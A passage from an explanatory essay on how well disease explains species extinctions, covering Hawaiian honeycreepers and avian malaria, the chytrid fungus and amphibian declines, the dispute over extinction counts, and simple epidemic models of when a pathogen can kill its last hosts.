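Of the 18 birds in the 2006 count of disease-related extinctions, 16 lived in Hawaii. The evidence for these birds is almost the reverse of that for the rats. Nobody recorded the supposed epidemics as they happened, but the same disease is still killing related birds.

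The mosquito *Culex quinquefasciatus*, which reached Hawaii as early as 1826, spreads both the avian malaria parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, and avian pox, a viral disease. If both diseases were circulating when a bird species disappeared, historical records can't separate their effects.

The timing of the extinctions fits the arrival of disease only loosely. McCallum and colleagues date the disappearance of at least 12 species of land birds to around 1900, when people first detected avian malaria on the islands. MacPhee and Greenwood place the presumed epidemics in the early nineteenth century, when the mosquito arrived. Pox may have struck first and malaria later, but that is a guess. The match around 1900 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because scientists first described malaria parasites in the 1880s and could not have detected the disease much earlier, even if it had long been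 present.

Honeycreepers were once common in the lowlands, and several surviving species now live only at elevations too cold for malaria to spread. This is stronger evidence that malaria caused their decline, but it isn't enough on its own, because people also cleared much of the lowland forest and brought in rats and competing birds.

The evidence for lethality is much better than for the rats. In the 1990s Carter Atkinson and colleagues let infected mosquitoes bite captive ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper that still survives in the wild. Nine in ten died after a single bite. Nutmeg mannikins, an Asian species introduced to Hawaii, did not become infected. The extinct honeycreepers may have been just as vulnerable as the ʻiʻiwi, but related species differ in vulnerability. Some populations of another honeycreeper, the ʻamakihi, now live in malarial lowland forest.

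Biologists have disagreed about how much the evidence proves. Daszak and Cunningham wrote in 1998 that the claim about Hawaiian birds remained unsubstantiated, and Schloegel still called it a hypothesis in 2006. McCallum and colleagues consider disease the most plausible main cause, or at least an important one, though this is not strictly proven.

MacPhee and Greenwood cite research showing that disease limits where susceptible birds can live, and they class this with habitat loss. An intact forest can be uninhabitable for an ʻiʻiwi if it is full of infected mosquitoes, so when disease drives a bird out, the cause may be recorded as habitat loss.

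Climate change is now making it possible to tell some of these explanations apart, because mosquitoes can live higher up as the mountains warm. If forest clearance were the only cause, birds in the remaining high forest should be safe for as long as it stands. If malaria is the main cause, they should disappear as the mosquitoes reach them, starting on islands with low summits such as Kauaʻi, whose highest point is only about 1,600 metres.

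The ʻakikiki, a small grey and white honeycreeper, lived only there. Smith, Abeli and colleagues give an estimate of 45 wild birds in 2021. Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) links the species' loss from the wild to malaria and warns that more native forest birds will go extinct.

Other species on Kauaʻi are now in danger too. *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria* (Schneck, late November 2026) describes an urgent search for the island's last honeycreepers and discusses whether moving them to islands with higher forests could save them. *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026) reports that conservationists are also changing their approach to mosquitoes as warming leaves them less time.

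The ʻakikiki is not extinct, because some survive in captivity. However, Maui Now's *Sudden and unexplained illness in honeycreepers reported at Maui Bird Conservation Center* (2026) reported a rise in deaths among the centre's captive birds in August, mainly ʻakikiki. Later that month the centre was still waiting for post-mortem results, according to Maui News' *Probe continues into endangered ‘akikiki deaths* (2026).

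If the captive flock died out, the history would resemble that of *Partula turgida*, in which one cause eliminated the wild population and perhaps another killed the last captives. An account based only on the final post-mortems could miss malaria, the disease that caused most of the decline. Smith, Abeli and colleagues recommend spreading captive animals across several institutions to guard against disease outbreaks. They found that at least 23 of the 30 animal species with usable data were held in fewer than ten institutions.

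They also found that a median of 11 years passed between the last sighting of a species in the wild and its first listing as Extinct in the Wild. Official counts of species lost in Hawaii will therefore probably lag years behind the actual losses.

The deaths of a species' last members may reveal little about why it declined. By 1997, biologists knew of only three poʻouli, a honeycreeper from Maui. They caught the last known bird in September 2004, and it died in captivity 78 days later. Even a perfect post-mortem could not have explained why so few were left seven years earlier.

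Several honeycreeper species very probably went extinct at least partly because of mosquito-borne disease, but nobody can say how much malaria contributed to any single extinction around 1900. If only laboratory evidence from the dying population counts, the rats qualify and none of the Hawaiian birds do, even though the evidence that the pathogen kills is far better for the birds. Whether a species qualifies under that rule depends partly on whether a collector happened to be on the island at the right time.

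### Cases that rest on suspicion

The evidence suggests but does not show that disease ended the thylacine. MacPhee and Greenwood report that captive thylacines suffered outbreaks resembling distemper, a viral disease of dogs and other carnivores, and that other Australian marsupials fell ill around the same time. Wild thylacines became extremely rare soon after 1900. But captive animals can catch diseases that never reach the wild population, symptoms resembling distemper are not enough to identify the virus, and hunting is a strong alternative explanation.

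MacPhee and Greenwood thought this case would be especially hard to test because distemper viruses store their genes in RNA, which breaks down more readily than DNA and which they did not expect to survive in museum skins or bone. That may have been too pessimistic, since researchers in Stockholm published RNA sequences in 2023 from a thylacine specimen about 130 years old. Finding distemper virus in several wild animals from the years of the collapse, and in none from earlier decades, would greatly strengthen the case for distemper.

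People have proposed that an epidemic wiped out the passenger pigeon, largely because such an abundant bird disappeared so quickly, but hunting could also explain the speed. Hunters raided the nesting colonies for adults and young, and each pair usually laid a single egg. If few chicks survive for a decade or so, the adults die of old age without being replaced, and the population can collapse quickly even without disease. The crowded colonies would have suited a contagious disease, but one that depended on crowding should have spread more slowly as the flocks shrank, so it doesn't explain the loss of the last birds well.

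In 1997 MacPhee and the virologist Preston Marx suggested that mammoths, giant ground sloths and other large mammals died out towards the end of the last Ice Age because people, or animals travelling with them, brought a "hyperdisease" to which they had no resistance. The disease would have needed a carrier species that stayed healthy, the ability to infect animals of all ages, and a death rate of 50–75%. Large mammals have long gaps between births, so heavy losses among their young would have hurt them most, which would help to explain why the biggest species were hit hardest.

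The idea is coherent, but nobody has found the pathogen. MacPhee himself and Greenwood concluded in 2013 that the possible fossil cases lack adequate corroboration, although some are compelling. The hypothesis also does badly on their test of repetition, because no known disease has wiped out dozens of unrelated large mammals across a continent. Hunting and climate change are both well-supported alternative explanations.

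Future work could still find direct evidence. Geneticists have reconstructed mammoth genomes and recovered the DNA of plague bacteria from medieval burial pits, so a pathogen whose genes are made of DNA might be detectable in Ice Age remains. Failing to find one would prove little, because pathogen DNA becomes undetectable before the host's does.

Missing tissue is also a problem for recent cases. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, began an unexplained decline in the 1980s and had apparently died out by 2010. Stored samples from those decades might show whether disease was responsible, but in 2013 MacPhee and Greenwood reported that nobody had yet investigated.

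### The cases ranked

The ranking below separates the last deaths from the wider decline where the evidence for the two differs.

| Case | Evidence for disease | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Partula turgida* | Parasite and severe tissue damage in the last snails | Later doubts about the parasite's role; a predator had emptied the wild | Strong for the last deaths, none for the wild decline |
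| ʻAkikiki | Malaria reached high forest as the wild birds disappeared; it kills a close relative | The species survives in captivity | Fairly strong for the loss from the wild; not an extinction |
| Hawaiian honeycreepers lost around 1900 | Malaria kills a living relative; several survivors live only where it is too cold for malaria | No record of the epidemics; forest clearance and introduced animals | Moderate to strong for the group, weak for any one species |
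| Maclear's rat | Sick animals seen; parasite DNA in two specimens, one confirmed | Lethality unknown; no specimens from before 1899 | Moderate |
| *Aylacostoma stigmaticum* | Outbreak killed the captive snails | Pathogen never identified; flooding had destroyed the habitat | Moderate for the last deaths, none for the wild decline |
| Bulldog rat | Vanished at the same time as Maclear's rat | No specimens from after 1899 | Weak to moderate |
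| Thylacine | Distemper-like illness in captive animals | No identified virus; heavy hunting | Weak |
| Ice Age mammals | A possible mechanism | No pathogen; hunting and climate change | Very weak |
| Passenger pigeon | Rapid collapse and crowded colonies | No diagnosis; hunting can explain the loss | Very weak |

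## The fungus that ended many frog species

Most of the extinctions ranked above involve one species or a small group on an island. Biologists blame the chytrid fungus Bd for wiping out dozens of frog species on several continents in about 50 years. The fungus and many of its host species survive, so researchers can study how it kills.

### How Bd kills a frog

Bd starts as a microscopic spore that swims through water with a single tail. When it reaches a frog, it burrows into the outer skin and grows into a sac that fills with new spores. The sac releases them at the skin's surface, and they either reinfect the same frog or swim to another.

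Frogs absorb water and salts through their skin, so a skin disease can kill them. *Enzootic frog pathogen Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Asian tropics* describes how the infected skin thickens and upsets the balance of water and salts until the heart stops. Sick frogs in Australia sat with their hind legs splayed, reacted slowly to touch, and went rigid and trembled when picked up.

Tadpoles usually survive infection because Bd lives in tissue that contains keratin, the tough protein in hair and nails, and tadpoles have keratin only in their mouthparts. They still carry the fungus, and when they turn into frogs, their new skin becomes vulnerable to it.

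Adults of some species also tolerate Bd. Ribeiro, Carvalho and colleagues report in *Bullfrog farms release virulent zoospores of the frog-killing fungus* that bullfrogs can carry heavy infections without falling ill. Tadpoles and tolerant adults both act as reservoir hosts. Freshwater invertebrates may also carry Bd, according to *Field Survey of Freshwater Invertebrates Reveals That Several Groups Are Potential Carriers* (2026).

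Bd grows well at fairly cool temperatures and dies when it dries out, so cool, wet mountain forests suit it. Many of the worst frog declines happened in those forests.

### From unexplained losses to a diagnosis

In the 1980s, frogs began to vanish from places where people had done no obvious damage. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* (2025) describes how herpetologists recognised at a congress in 1989 that the problem was global, then argued over whether some of the losses were natural population fluctuations.

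*Witnessing extinction in real time*, a field biologist's memoir, describes returning to a protected forest in Central America in December 1996. The habitat was intact and the weather was ideal for frogs, but many of them died in the researchers' hands. Over the next few weeks the team found dozens of dead or dying frogs and finally had bodies to examine.

Australian researchers had begun collecting sick frogs in Queensland three years earlier, because the pattern of declines there looked like a spreading infection. In 1998 Lee Berger, then a doctoral student at James Cook University, and her colleagues reported that an unknown fungus was killing frogs in both Australia and Central America. They also infected healthy frogs with it, and many died. The mycologist Joyce Longcore and her colleagues named the fungus the following year, using samples from animals that had died at the National Zoo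 in Washington.

By then many of the affected species had already declined or disappeared. Biologists could link the fungus to most of these losses only in retrospect.

### The sharp-snouted day frog

The sharp-snouted day frog, *Taudactylus acutirostris*, was still dying while the pathologists were at work. It lived along rainforest streams in the uplands of Queensland, Australia, across a range of about 14,000 square kilometres. In *The Decline of the Sharp-Snouted Day Frog (Taudactylus acutirostris)*, Schloegel, Hero and colleagues (2006) argued that the frog was the first free-ranging animal species shown to have gone extinct through infection, although they ended that claim with a question mark in their subtitle.

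The frog disappeared first from the south of its range, and by 1988 it was gone from every known site south of the Daintree River. Along one 100-metre stretch of stream, surveyors counted 48 calling males in 1989, but only one adult and several tadpoles a year later. The last large population, at Big Tableland in the north, crashed in 1993.

That October, researchers took sick and dead frogs from the forest to a laboratory in Townsville and examined them the same day. They cultured for bacteria and viruses and searched the tissue with an electron microscope. The only pathogen they found was the chytrid fungus, in damaged skin.

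Collectors had also taken healthy-looking tadpoles to Melbourne's zoo. Those that turned into frogs died, probably of chytridiomycosis. These deaths are useful evidence because drought or pollution in the frogs' home streams could not have caused them. Tadpoles can carry Bd without symptoms, so they may well have brought it with them.

People saw one sharp-snouted day frog in 1996 and a female carrying eggs in 1997. Extensive searches up to 2004 found no others. Schloegel and colleagues expected the Red List to move the species from Critically Endangered to Extinct within ten years. MDWiki's *Sharp snouted day frog* now lists it as extinct, citing a 2022 assessment.

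This case has good evidence of three of the four kinds that a convincing attribution needs. The dying frogs carried the pathogen in damaged skin, the same pathogen killed other frogs in an experiment, and the rival explanations are weak. Earlier researchers had found no sign that drought, floods, habitat destruction or poor water quality explained the declines in the region. People had mined Big Tableland since 1887 and logged it until 1963, yet the frog was most abundant there in 1991 and 1992.

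There is no proof that Bd was absent before the decline. No one examined dying frogs at the southern sites either, so Schloegel and colleagues could not be certain that the fungus had wiped out the species across its whole range. They concluded that it was the direct cause of the extinction and probably the underlying cause as well.

This evidence is still stronger than the evidence for either Christmas Island rat. The strict count of three extinctions omits the frog because it was based on the 2004 Red List, which did not yet class the frog as Extinct. Adding the frog brings the count to four, or about 0.5% of recorded extinctions.

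Such evidence is unusual. Three other Australian frogs, the southern day frog and the two gastric-brooding frogs, were last seen between 1979 and 1985. Biologists suspect Bd caused all three extinctions, but nobody was examining dead frogs for it at the time.

### The global count

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the worldwide damage in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (a panzootic is the animal equivalent of a pandemic). They combined information from the Red List, published research and amphibian specialists, and sorted the declining species by how much their populations had shrunk.

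If someone had diagnosed fatal infections in wild animals, the researchers attributed the decline to chytridiomycosis. Otherwise, they asked whether the decline had the features of a chytrid epidemic. Most of their evidence is of this second, retrospective kind.

Researchers concluded that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5% of those described. Bd was responsible in every case except that of the European fire salamander, which is infected by a related fungus, *B. salamandrivorans*.

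| Outcome | Species | Share of the 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild | 90 | 18% |
| Lost more than 90% of their numbers | 124 | 25% |
| Declined less severely | 287 | 57% |

By the same paper's count, white-nose syndrome had caused declines in six bat species and West Nile virus in 23 bird species.

The losses were concentrated in a few places. Central America, Mexico and the Caribbean had 228 of the declining species, and South America outside Brazil had another 150. Europe had five and Asia none. The declines peaked in the 1980s, with a smaller peak in the early 2000s. Large frogs that live in permanently wet places declined most. Species with wide ranges declined less, perhaps because some of their populations live where the fungus grows poorly.

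Few species have recovered. Scheele and colleagues had trend data for 292 of the surviving species, and 60 of those (20%, or 12% of all 501 species) showed early signs of recovery. Most of these recoveries were small increases in individual populations. A species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a one in ten chance of recovery.

Some recoveries are substantial, though. Newell, Goldingay and Brooks (2013), in *Population Recovery following Decline in an Endangered Stream-Breeding Frog (Mixophyes fleayi)*, followed Fleay's barred frog in eastern Australia for seven years and found that its numbers along two streams rose three- to tenfold. The fungus can still kill frogs in a recovered population, as the title of *Recovered frog populations coexist with endemic Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis despite load‐dependent mortality* indicates.

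### The dispute over the evidence

Lambert and Womack (2020), writing with twelve colleagues, tried to reproduce the 2019 assessment from its published data and could not. The original team had given each species a score for the strength of the evidence linking its decline to the disease:

- For 11.6% of the species, the only evidence was an expert's opinion.
- For 83.8%, there was also correlative evidence, such as declines in other species at the same place.
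- For 4.6%, or 23 species, there was robust sampling from before and after the decline.

When Lambert and Womack rebuilt the scores from the data table, more than half changed. Many species dropped from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. About 22% of the relevant cells were blank or held unclear answers. Even among the 23 species with the best evidence, more than three-quarters had scores that they could not clearly confirm. One survey of expert opinion was the only reference for 21 species that supposedly had evidence beyond expert opinion.

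They also warned that specialists may overrate the threat they study, and pointed out that the cited papers often blamed other causes. They accepted that Bd had harmed amphibians, but argued that nobody could tell from the published data which species it had harmed, or how many.

An earlier warning came from *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (2011), which looked at 421 species that the Red List described as threatened by the disease. Researchers had both identified Bd and confirmed that it caused illness in only 15% of them.

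The original team replied in Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020), *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*. They explained that the critics had relied on four columns of the data table, which were not meant to hold all the evidence. The scores also drew on 454 references and, in some cases, on expert judgement that the team had cross-checked. They added that the critics' method cast doubt on some of the best-documented declines.

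They defended the use of older papers that blamed other causes. A 1989 study, for example, noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought. Nobody knew about Bd then, and later work showed that the fungus had contributed to the decline.

The critics are right that an outsider cannot rebuild the scores from the table, and the reply confirms this while explaining why the two differ. However, a blank cell is not evidence against disease, and a decline from 1982 can only be diagnosed in retrospect. The figure of 501 is best read as a careful estimate by specialists. The critics offered no total of their own and did not work out how many of the 90 presumed extinctions would fail their check.

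The findings about which frogs suffer most are less certain than the finding that Bd caused many declines. If specialists blamed Bd for a decline partly because it affected stream frogs in cool, wet mountains, an analysis of the declines blamed on Bd will tend to find that same pattern.

### A test with museum frogs

Researchers can use old specimens to test whether this kind of retrospective attribution works. In *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*, Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) studied frogs from the Boracéia Biological Station in Brazil's Atlantic Forest. Between 1979 and 1982, five species apparently disappeared from the site and six others declined drastically. Biologists have argued about the cause ever since.

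The team tested swabs from 327 preserved frogs for Bd's DNA. They found it in none of the 230 frogs collected before the decline and in 57 of the 97 collected after it. If even 2% of the earlier frogs had been infected, the chance of finding none in 230 would be about 1%. On Christmas Island, by comparison, researchers had only three rats from before the suspected parasite arrived.

Pathologists who did not know the DNA results examined skin from 55 of the frogs. They saw the fungus in most of the frogs that had tested positive and in none that had tested negative. The team also checked whether DNA in the older frogs had decayed too much to detect, and concluded that it had not.

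Most of the infected frogs belonged to species that had not declined, in which 34 of 42 specimens carried Bd. None of the 15 specimens from the three declining species that collectors could still find in the 1980s carried it, so a study that tested only declining species would have found no Bd. Boyette and colleagues suggest that these three species escaped exposure because they breed on land, while tolerant species carried the fungus and the vulnerable stream-breeders had already disappeared.

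The results strongly suggest that Bd arrived at about the time of the decline. They don't rule out a contribution from extreme weather, which other researchers have proposed, because nobody collected frogs at the site between 1978 and 1982. The study also covers just one site, and a species that vanished there may survive elsewhere. Still, it provides evidence from before the decline, which is missing for the sharp-snouted day frog, and it supports the specialists' judgement in a case where they had no diagnosis.

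### What "presumed extinct" means

Scheele and colleagues classed some of the 90 species as extinct and presumed others extinct after searches found none. Many of these frogs are small, lived on a few remote mountains and were never common, so a few survivors could go unnoticed for decades. Some of the 90 may also survive in captivity, since the paper counts species that are extinct in the wild.

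Other frogs have been rediscovered besides the two harlequin toads and the Honduran frog already removed from the 2006 count. *Mitigating amphibian disease* has pictures of several from Costa Rica, including the harlequin toad *Atelopus varius*. Each rediscovery of a species on the list would lower the 90 by one but leave the 501 unchanged, because the species would still have declined. Nobody seems to have published a running total of how many of the 90 have been rediscovered since 2019.

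The total could also rise, because another 124 species had lost more than 90% of their numbers and some may since have died out. Bd has also infected frog species that scientists had not yet described, so it may have driven some extinct before anyone named them.

Papers often misreport the number of extinctions. *Pathogens and planetary change* (Carlson, Brookson and colleagues, 2025) states that Bd has caused at least 90 extinctions, without the word "presumed". McCallum and colleagues cite the same 2019 paper for more than 70. *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico* (2025) reports the 90 species as 90 populations that died out locally, which would be a much smaller loss. *Is Chytridiomycosis an Emerging Infectious Disease in Asia?* (2011) gives more than 200 extinctions, but other papers use that number for declines and extinctions combined.

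### Where the fungus came from

Biologists have at different times traced Bd to Africa, North America, South America, Japan and the Asian mainland. In *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines*, O'Hanlon, Rieux and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes of 234 samples of the fungus from around the world to try to settle the question.

The samples fell into four main lineages. Biologists blame one of them, the global panzootic lineage, for most of the declines. Another, which the team found mainly in wild South Korean frogs, was the most diverse, with about three times as many genetic differences between samples as the others.

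Populations build up genetic differences over time, so one founded recently by a few migrants has had little time to do so. The Korean lineage also shared more of its variation with the world's other Bd than any other lineage, and its genome looked like that of a stable, long-established population. The infected Korean frogs showed no illness, as expected if frogs and fungus had long lived together. The main weakness is that the team had only eight samples of this lineage.

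O'Hanlon and colleagues dated the spread using samples of known age. Later samples of the panzootic lineage had more mutations than earlier ones, so the team could calculate a mutation rate. From that rate, they estimated that the lineage's common ancestor lived in about 1898 based on nuclear DNA, or about 1962 based on mitochondrial DNA. The margins of error are wide (1809 to 1941 and 1859 to 1988), but both dates are far more recent than an earlier estimate of 26,000 years ago, which assumed that the fungus mutates more than 300 times more slowly.

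The dates fit the growth of the international trade in amphibians for pets, food and medical use. The team found every main lineage in traded animals, and identified ten cases in which a traded amphibian carried a type of Bd from another part of the world. Bullfrogs, which people farm for meat, make good carriers because they stay healthy when infected. Some amphibians also travel by accident, such as the Asian toads that recently reached Madagascar hidden in mining equipment.

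Some lineages are more dangerous than others. When the researchers infected young common toads, the panzootic lineage killed more than the three others they tested. Lineages can also meet and exchange genes. Karen Lips, a biologist who has studied the declines in Central America, told The Scientist (*Origin of frog killing chytrid fungus found*) that Bd is "a whole portfolio of pathogens". She argued that this makes trade controls still worthwhile, even though the fungus has already spread around the world.

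O'Hanlon and colleagues could not tell whether one lineage of the fungus, found in both Brazil and Korea, had spread from Asia to South America or the other way. Ribeiro, Ernetti and colleagues (2025), in *Origin and global spread of an endemic chytrid fungus lineage*, concluded that it came from Brazil and spread through the bullfrog trade. Vet Candy's *Deadly to amphibians, a fungal strain emerged in Brazil* reports that the lineage was present in Brazil by 1916, about two decades before the first bullfrogs arrived there. Agência FAPESP, the news service of the foundation that funded the work, adds that there are no records of frog exports from Korea to the other affected countries.

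This finding concerns a regional lineage and does not show that the panzootic lineage came from Brazil. Bruce Waldman, who worked on the 2018 study, said in The Wildlife Society's *Lethal frog fungus has origins in Brazil* that the new evidence was strong. He added that increasingly old records of Bd on several continents were "complicating a simple origin narrative". Those records now go back to 1888 in the United States and 1894 in Mexico.

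The old records can be reconciled with a recent panzootic because most studies of museum frogs detect Bd without identifying its lineage, so the early infections may have come from milder types. At Boracéia, every 1983 sample that researchers could assign to a lineage belonged to the panzootic one, and they first detected the Brazilian lineage there in 1984. *Host Genus and Habitat Use Shape the Distribution of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Lineages* (2026) still gives East Asia as the most likely origin of Bd as a whole.

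### One fungus against all other diseases

The loose count of extinctions by disease rises from about 95 to about 115 if it uses the 2019 paper's 90 extinctions instead of McCallum and colleagues' figure of more than 70. Disease then accounts for roughly 11% to 12% of recorded extinctions. Whether Bd caused more extinctions than all other diseases combined depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | Extinctions attributed to Bd | Extinctions attributed to all other diseases |
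|---|---|---|
| Strict: laboratory evidence from the dying population | 1 | 3 |
| The 2006 count, corrected | At most 6 | At least 20 |
| Loose: any plausible case, including presumed extinctions | 90 | 25 |

Under the loose rule, Bd's cases would still outnumber the 25 others even if nearly three-quarters of its 90 proved wrong or the frogs were found alive. A standard of proof strict enough to exclude that many frogs would also exclude most of the other cases, since 16 of them are Hawaiian birds that nobody examined for disease as they died out. Bd has a smaller share in the 2006 count mainly because the Red List had declared few of the missing frogs extinct by 2004.

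One fungus, Bd, caused these extinctions, mostly through a single lineage that people carried around the world within about a century, so they are not independent events. Bd can add up to 90 species to a count of those driven extinct by disease, but it should count only once in an estimate of how often pathogens capable of causing extinction appear.

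## When a pathogen can kill the last of its hosts

Bd is unusual in having driven so many species extinct. Most lethal epidemics end with some hosts still alive, because an infected animal has to pass the disease on before it dies, and this gets harder as healthy animals become scarce. A simple model shows how this works and which assumptions have to fail before a disease can kill every host.

### Why most lethal diseases burn out

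Suppose a population has no births and every infected animal dies. Let S be the number of healthy animals and I the number of infected animals. Under density-dependent transmission, new infections occur at a rate of βSI a week, where SI is the number of possible pairs of one healthy and one infected animal, and β measures how readily such a pair produces an infection. Infected animals die at a rate of αI a week, so each one lives for an average of 1/α weeks after infection.

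The number of infected animals therefore changes at this rate:

βSI − αI = (βS − α) × I

The outbreak grows only while βS is larger than α, that is, when S is above α/β. Below that threshold, infected animals die faster than they infect others, so the outbreak shrinks.

Suppose β is 0.002 and α is 0.5. Infected animals live for two weeks on average, and the threshold is 0.5/0.002, or 250 healthy animals. In a population of 1,000, the first case infects two others a week for two weeks, or four in total. Epidemiologists call this number R₀, the basic reproduction number.

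The outbreak grows until only 250 healthy animals remain. By then about 400 others are infected, and they keep infecting more as the outbreak declines, so the final number of survivors is well below 250. Dividing the rate of change of I by the rate of change of S removes time from the equations, and integrating the result shows that I + S − 250 × ln(S) stays constant. At the start S is 1,000 and I is almost zero, and at the end I is zero again, so solving for the final S gives about 20 healthy animals.

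The disease killed 98% of the population and then disappeared. None of the 20 survivors is immune, but if someone reintroduced the pathogen, it could not spread far until their descendants numbered more than 250.

The result depends heavily on how crowded the animals are at the start. The table compares different numbers of animals in the same area, with β and α held constant.

| Healthy animals at the start | Animals infected by the first case (R₀) | Healthy animals at the end |
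|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 4 | About 20 |
| 1,500 | 6 | About 4 |
| 2,000 | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

The largest population ends up with the fewest survivors because more animals are infected when the outbreak passes the threshold. De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, observe that the simplest models of this kind always predict that a specialist pathogen will die out before its host, since S never quite reaches zero in the equations. In a real population, though, the figure of about 0.7 of an animal in the last row of the table means roughly an even chance that none survives. Density-dependent transmission therefore makes extinction less likely but doesn't rule it out.

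Even when every infected animal dies, how quickly the disease kills matters. If infected animals died four times as fast (α = 2), the threshold would rise to 1,000 and the outbreak could not take off in a population of that size. If they died half as fast (α = 0.25), the first case would infect eight others and the outbreak would probably leave no survivors. Lafferty and Gerber (2002) explain in *Good Medicine for Conservation Biology* that diseases that kill rapidly tend to die out locally, so biologists expect diseases of intermediate severity to reduce host populations the most.

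A pathogen can also run out of hosts without killing them if those who recover become immune, and measles is the classic example. *Extinction thresholds in host–parasite dynamics* (Deredec and Courchamp, 2003) cites an estimate that measles needs a community of about 250,000 people to persist, because a smaller one doesn't produce new susceptible children fast enough between epidemics. The paper distinguishes this persistence threshold from the lower invasion threshold, the number of hosts a pathogen needs to start spreading.

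### When scarcity does not slow the disease

The threshold exists because the model assumes that animals meet less often as their numbers fall. But an animal may seek out the same number of mates each season whether the population is large or small, and a mosquito will keep looking until it finds something to bite. Modellers therefore usually assume frequency-dependent transmission for sexually transmitted diseases and insect-borne ones, such as avian malaria in Hawaii.

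In this version, new infections occur at a rate of βSI/N, where N is the total number of living animals, S + I. β is now the number of animals one infected animal would infect in a week if all its contacts were healthy. With β at 2 and α still at 0.5, an outbreak among 1,000 animals begins as before, with each early case infecting two others a week and four in total.

It ends differently. In proportion to their numbers, healthy animals decline at a rate of βI/N, while infected animals change at a rate of βS/N − α. The ratio of infected to healthy animals grows at the difference between these rates:

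(βS/N − α) + βI/N = β − α

The population size cancels out of the equation because S + I equals N. With these numbers, the ratio grows at a rate of 1.5, or about 4.5-fold every week, whether 1,000 animals remain or ten. If one animal in 1,000 is infected at the start, fewer than one healthy animal is left after about eight weeks. Nearly 180 infected animals are still alive then, and they all die too.

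Miller, White and colleagues (2007), in *Host-parasite population dynamics*, describe this as deterministic extinction, meaning that it follows from the equations without chance events. It requires the disease to be fully lethal, since any animals that recovered and stayed immune would survive. Births can also prevent it. If healthy animals increase at a net rate of b, the ratio grows at β − α − b instead, so a species that breeds fast enough can outpace a slow-spreading disease.

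Real diseases seldom fit either formula exactly. Deredec and Courchamp describe the two as ends of a continuum and report that neither matched the data well in several experimental tests. An animal in a crowded population can have only so many contacts, so adding more animals makes little difference, but in a sparse population it may struggle to find any. A disease can therefore be frequency-dependent while hosts are common and become density-dependent once they are rare, which restores the protective threshold. The risk of extinction depends on how often the last few dozen animals meet, and biologists usually have the least data about that stage.

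### Reservoirs, infected ground and bad luck

A reservoir host also removes the threshold, because the vulnerable species doesn't have to sustain an outbreak itself. Suppose a reservoir infects a tenth of the remaining healthy animals each week, and every infected animal dies. A population of 1,000 then falls below one in about 66 weeks unless births replace the losses, because each animal's risk stays the same as the population shrinks. Tadpoles and tolerant species act as reservoirs of Bd for vulnerable frogs.

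Lafferty and Gerber give the example of the Allegheny woodrat in North America. Raccoons there carry a roundworm that is far more dangerous to some other mammals than to raccoons. The woodrat collects raccoon droppings for its nests, and so many woodrats die from the worm that they apparently cannot persist where raccoons are common. Becoming rare does not protect the woodrat, because the worm survives in raccoons.

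A pathogen may almost always need a reservoir host to drive a species extinct in the wild. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), an article on Tasmanian devils, reported no known case in which a pathogen confined to one host species had driven that species extinct. The pathogens in the best-supported wild cases described so far have other hosts. Bd infects many amphibian species, bird malaria infects many bird species, and the parasite suspected of killing the Christmas Island rats also lives in black rats.

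Some pathogens can survive outside a host, which has much the same effect. A fungus that persists in soil, water or the walls of a cave can infect an animal that has no living neighbours. Carlson and colleagues note that several of the prominent extinctions that biologists attribute to disease involve fungi of this kind.

Small populations can also die out by chance. If each animal independently has a 2% chance of escaping infection, a population of 1,000 will almost certainly have survivors. In a colony of 50, the chance that none escapes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A colony that small would normally be below the threshold for density-dependent spread, but crowding in captivity could let the disease keep spreading.

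Survivors may also be too few to recover. In many species, animals at low density fail to find mates or lose the benefits of living in a group, which biologists call an Allee effect. When the effect is strong enough, a population that falls below a certain size keeps shrinking even after the disease has gone. If the outbreak in the first example left 20 animals and the species needed 50 to sustain itself, the species would die out even with no further infections. Deredec and Courchamp argue that the outcome depends on whether a declining population first becomes too small to sustain itself or too small to sustain the pathogen. They add that a census can make a population look safer than it is, because some living animals may be too sick to breed.

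Repeated epidemics increase all these dangers by making population sizes less stable. *Exposing extinction risk analysis to pathogens* (Gerber, McCallum and colleagues, 2005) compared simulated populations held in check by disease with others limited by ordinary crowding. Disease caused wider swings because both the chance of an epidemic and the damage it did increased with density. Populations grew until an epidemic cut them back sharply, which made them more likely to fall to dangerously low numbers. Forecasts that ignored the effects of density were also too optimistic more often for the diseased populations than for the others.

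De Castro and Bolker found that field studies of extinction by disease cited small populations and reservoirs more often than any other factors. These citations reflect what biologists have proposed, and a small population or a neighbouring species that tolerates the pathogen is easier to notice than a change in contact rates. Even so, the two factors fit the island cases well.

### Whether evolution makes diseases milder

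Optimal virulence theory, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie rely on, assumes a trade-off. A strain that multiplies faster inside its host may infect more animals each week, but it also kills the host sooner, so it has less time to spread.

The table compares three imaginary strains of a disease, all of which kill every host they infect. The growth rate is the number of infections a week minus the death rate, in a population where almost every host is still healthy.

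| Strain | Infections per week | Average weeks until death | Total infections per case | Early growth rate per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Fast | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

Once a disease is established in a population, selection should favor the intermediate strain because each case causes the most new cases, even though the strain kills all its hosts. A milder strain has an advantage only if sparing the host lets it infect more animals overall.

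Early in an epidemic, when healthy hosts are plentiful, the fast strain spreads best. It infects fewer animals per case than the intermediate strain, but it infects them sooner, and they in turn infect others sooner. Most of the deaths from a new disease may therefore happen while selection still favours rapid killing.

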